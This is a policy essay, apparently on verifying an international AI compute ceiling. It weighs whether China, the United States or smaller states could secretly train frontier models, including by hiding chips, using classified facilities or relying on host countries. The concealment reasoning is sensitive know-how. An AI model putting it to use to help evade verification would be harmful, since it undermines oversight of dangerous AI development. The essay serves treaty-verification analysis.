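China's official targets are not a reliable guide to what it is building. CSIS suspects that China deliberately set a misleading national goal of 300 quintillion operations per second, which was ambitious but not alarming enough to provoke Washington. Strider added up announced projects and projected more than 750 quintillion, about 760,000 H100e if the figure counts 16-bit operations. The gap is consistent with CSIS's suspicion, but it could also exist because provinces announced more capacity than anyone needs.

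The best evidence on how well China keeps this kind of secret is a chip-smuggling campaign that leaked. Buckley and Barnes report in *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal* that the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency, created a team, reporting directly to the minister, Chen Yixin, to help Chinese companies get and smuggle chips. The campaign had been running for at least two years when serving and former officials from Asia, Europe and the United States described it to reporters, and their agencies may have known much earlier. Smuggling involves foreign sellers, so it is more exposed than a hall of Huawei chips would be, and two years is already longer than the smaller program needs.

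### The military complex near Beijing

The claim that China may already have a site for such a program originated in one newsletter post. The Financial Times had obtained satellite images of a construction site of about 1,500 acres southwest of Beijing, where work seems to have begun in mid-2024. Taiwan News reports that US officials think the deep holes there will hold wartime bunkers for Chinese leaders. Renny Babiarz, a former analyst at the US agency that interprets satellite images, saw several possible underground facilities but said a fuller assessment would need more data. Global Construction Review's *China building ‘doomsday fortress’ 10 times bigger than Pentagon* describes more than 100 cranes at the site.

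Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, then suggested in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex could also hide a large data center. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Webster argues the site has room for a single big campus, a reason for heavy security, and a lake nearby for cooling. He labels the post personal opinion and says his own non-specialist review of the images found no public evidence of AI computing.

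This is speculation, and the evidence barely makes it more likely. Guards, secrecy and excavation are expected at any wartime command center, so they are almost no evidence of chips. The lake also weakens the idea, because warming is detectable in still water. To take the claim seriously, an analyst would need evidence that a bunker doesn't explain, such as cooling equipment far too large for the offices or a 100 MW power supply.

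### The United States

Errors in counting chips would hide a program even more easily in the United States than in China, because the smaller program would take less than 0.1% of the American stock of AI chips and the larger about 0.7%. But the government owns few of these chips. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, so the government would have to buy, rent or requisition what it needs, and the companies' accountants and engineers would notice.

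The Apollo-scale project that Berg and Ho modeled would cost about $244 billion a year. Pooling private companies' chips would by itself give it four to five times the computing power of the largest existing effort. Its 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW, more than New York City uses on average. The government could use emergency powers to put its generator orders ahead of everyone else's. Berg and Ho don't specify how secret the project would be, but nobody could hide one this large.

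A secret program would be far cheaper. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion, and a building for them costs another $1 billion to $1.5 billion. Over three years, the annual cost would be about 1.5% of the roughly $100 billion that the United States spends on intelligence each year.

The United States is also building facilities that could host such a program. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* relayed a report that the Pentagon wants to put copies of commercial models in accredited data centers and train them further on secret material such as surveillance reports. Company staff would rarely have access, and only with a security clearance. In July, the cloud company CoreWeave and the contractor Leidos announced that they would run AI computing inside sealed government facilities (Constantin 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos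 are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). Constantin writes that the constraint is clearance rather than chips.

None of this breaks any rule today, and training a finished model on intelligence reports probably takes far less computing than pre-training one. But it means the United States may already have training sites staffed by people with security clearances and closed to foreign inspectors when a ceiling is signed. China would have as much reason to suspect those sites as the United States has to suspect a Chinese bunker.

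Both plans became public early, one through a defense official who spoke to a reporter and the other through a press release. Work inside classified buildings can stay secret for years. The US Air Force flew the F-117 stealth aircraft for seven years before acknowledging it in 1988, but that program was lawful, which makes people more willing to stay quiet. The National Security Agency's interception of Americans' international calls without warrants, which began in late 2001, is closer to a breach of an agreement. The New York Times exposed it after four years, including about one year when the paper held the story at the government's request. Four years is long enough for the smaller program and possibly for the larger.

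Congress would also be an obstacle, but a smaller one than it seems, because the law allows the defense secretary to brief only eight members on the most sensitive military programs. Four of them belong to the minority party, and a president would have to trust them to keep quiet about a broken treaty. If Congress had written the ceiling into American law, every engineer on the program would also be taking part in something illegal and could report it to an inspector general, while a Chinese engineer would have no comparable office.

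The companies' employees might be harder to silence than Congress. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on a Pentagon project to analyze drone video, and Google let the contract lapse. If employees objected today, some politicians would listen. VOA reports that in November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning about loss of human control, and Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. A president could avoid most company employees by using military staff and contractors, but the people who know how to train frontier models mostly work at the companies.

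China would be looking too. Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine* cites a European agency's estimate that the Chinese state employs about 600,000 people on intelligence and security. Many of them presumably watch Chinese citizens, so the number is a poor measure of what Beijing would find out in Nevada. Its analysts could also read building permits, company filings and a free press.

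### Smaller states

No other state comes close to passing all six tests, and most fail on chips. The table lists the test on which each looks weakest.

| State | Strengths | Weakest test |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Secrecy, power, mathematicians | Chips |
| United Kingdom | Researchers | Exposure: shares intelligence and suppliers with the United States |
| France | Nuclear power, its own AI companies | Chips: buys nearly all from American designers |
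| Israel | Researchers, secrecy | Chips, for the same reason |
| Gulf states | Money, power, land | Researchers; also US license conditions on their chips |
| India | Engineers, power | Chips |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment, money | Secrecy |
| South Korea | HBM, a deal for about 260,000 Nvidia chips | Exposure to the United States |
| Taiwan | Makes most of the world's AI processors | Exposure to both China and the United States |
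| North Korea | Secrecy | Chips, then power |

A shortage of chips matters less when the ceiling is low. Russia's fastest listed supercomputer, Yandex's Chervonenkis, has about 1,600 A100s, equivalent to about 500 H100s. It could pass a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in a little over two months, but would need almost two years for 10^25 and almost 200 years for 10^27. Russia surely has other chips, some smuggled, though no public count is reliable. A low ceiling would therefore make nearly every state in the table a suspect, even North Korea, which could try to rent access to chips it can't buy.

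Several of these states have shown that they can keep secrets from a superpower. American scientists visited Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1960s without finding the underground plant that separated plutonium, and India prepared its 1998 nuclear tests without US satellites giving warning. Taiwan, by contrast, failed to hide its nuclear weapons program. The United States recruited Chang Hsien-yi, a deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, and forced Taiwan to shut the program down after he defected in 1988. A secret AI program in Taiwan would attract both American and Chinese interest. But chips could go missing in Taiwan before anyone else had recorded them, an advantage no other small state has.

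South Korea and Japan would have trouble justifying a breach. It would put their companies' trade with both superpowers at risk for a model that their American ally would probably match within months.

### Hosts and holdouts

A state that lacks the chips can host a project for a larger ally that has them. The ally would supply the chips and researchers, and the host would provide a building and power and keep the project secret. Southeast Asia already houses much of China's rented computing. The largest item in ChinaTalk's estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses through the American company Oracle. These arrangements are commercial, and most are legal. A rule that Washington announced on 16 November would make them harder. Buckley and Barnes report that it will require overseas data centers to have a license before they supply large amounts of computing to companies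 based in China, Russia or Iran. It should take effect around mid-February 2027.

A host country helps a secret program most if it buys the chips itself, since its ally's accounts then show no gap. But a second government then knows about the program, and it could copy the model, demand more money or sell the secret to the other side. North Korea helped Syria build the Al Kibar reactor, according to US officials, and Israel's photographs of it came from the Syrian side. Russia is perhaps the most natural host for China because it has hydropower, remote sites and little fear of further sanctions. But The Insider's *Shooting Starlink* draws on secret documents from closed Russian–Chinese military forums, where the two sides discussed drones that use AI, among other weapons. Journalists obtained those documents, so a joint data center would not obviously be easier to keep secret.

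A state that never joins the agreement breaks no promise by training above the ceiling, and inspectors have no right to enter it. MIRI worries that member states would use non-member states to continue work they have banned at home, and that researchers would move there. It proposes denying non-members chips and the machines that make them, forbidding members' citizens from helping them, and offering supervised computing to states that join. Non-members that came close to superintelligence would face the same escalating response as a member that cheats.

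MIRI argues that outsiders without large stocks of chips could not finish frontier training in a reasonable time, and that the chips they have would wear out. This is convincing for a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. Under MIRI's own ceiling of 10^24, a few hundred H100e would be enough, and most medium-sized countries have those. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with states that seek a dangerous technology. Sanctions and sabotage did slow Iran, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. A government that wanted to follow North Korea's example with AI would need far less equipment than North Korea did, at least while the ceiling is low.

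### Would they want to?

A government able to cheat may still not want to. If its leaders believe that advanced AI could escape human control, a secret program endangers them as well as everyone else. Whether that fear is enough depends on what else is at stake. A government that only weighs costs and benefits will cheat if

(1 − p) × V > p × C + q × D

Here p is the chance of being caught, V the value of the lead, C the loss from being caught, q the chance that the program causes a disaster, and D the loss from that disaster. Suppose V and C are both 10 and D is 1,000. If the chance of being caught is 40%, the expected gain from the lead is 6 and the expected loss from being caught is 4, so a leader would refrain if he thought the chance of disaster was above 0.2%. If the chance of being caught is 6%, as estimated for a program of 10^25 FLOP that a state prepared before signing, he would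 refrain only if he thought the chance of disaster was above about 0.9%.

These numbers are invented, but they show why the argument from fear is stronger than it first seems. Even a small chance of catastrophe outweighs a large prize if the leader takes the catastrophe seriously.

The reply is that fear affects where governments set the ceiling more than whether they keep to it. Frightened governments will agree on a low ceiling with a wide margin of safety. A model somewhat over the ceiling but within that margin looks useful and fairly safe to its builder, so q is small for a small breach, and the temptation to cheat returns at the lower ceiling. But governments sometimes keep promises they could profitably break, because they value their reputation or expect to need the next agreement. The main disagreement about motive is probably how much weight to give this.

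Whether a state would try also depends on what its leaders fear. Chen Yixin wrote in September that AI was "directly threatening our political security", but also that whoever masters it will have "grasped the pulse of the times", according to Mint. That kind of fear is a reason to get more AI, and to get it first. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) reports that Xi and Trump have both endorsed human control over AI in some form, but that Trump has also said "whoever wins AI wins" and China's latest five-year plan calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that Beijing has made AGI part of a single state-directed project. If that is right, Chinese leaders would be giving up something they have planned for by accepting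 a ceiling, though this doesn't tell us how much risk they see in AGI.

If a leader believes the rival is cheating, he may value a secret program more because it would also keep him from falling behind. V might then rise from 10 to 15. At a 40% chance of being caught, he would refrain only if the chance of disaster was above 0.5%, instead of 0.2%. And if he expects the rival to cause the disaster anyway, his own program would add little to the risk.

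People can form such beliefs without much evidence. Qian found that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead over China would be enough, and she thinks Americans overrate China's advantages in electricity and talent because they are anxious about losing. Under a ceiling, the same anxiety could make Americans suspicious of every unexplained building in China.

The Soviet biological weapons program shows how officials can justify breaking a treaty by believing that a rival is breaking it too. Ken Alibek, a senior official at Biopreparat, believed for years that the United States was secretly violating the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and that his own work was a necessary response. In December 1991 he visited American sites as part of an exchange of inspections and saw that the American weapons program was gone, and he defected the following year.
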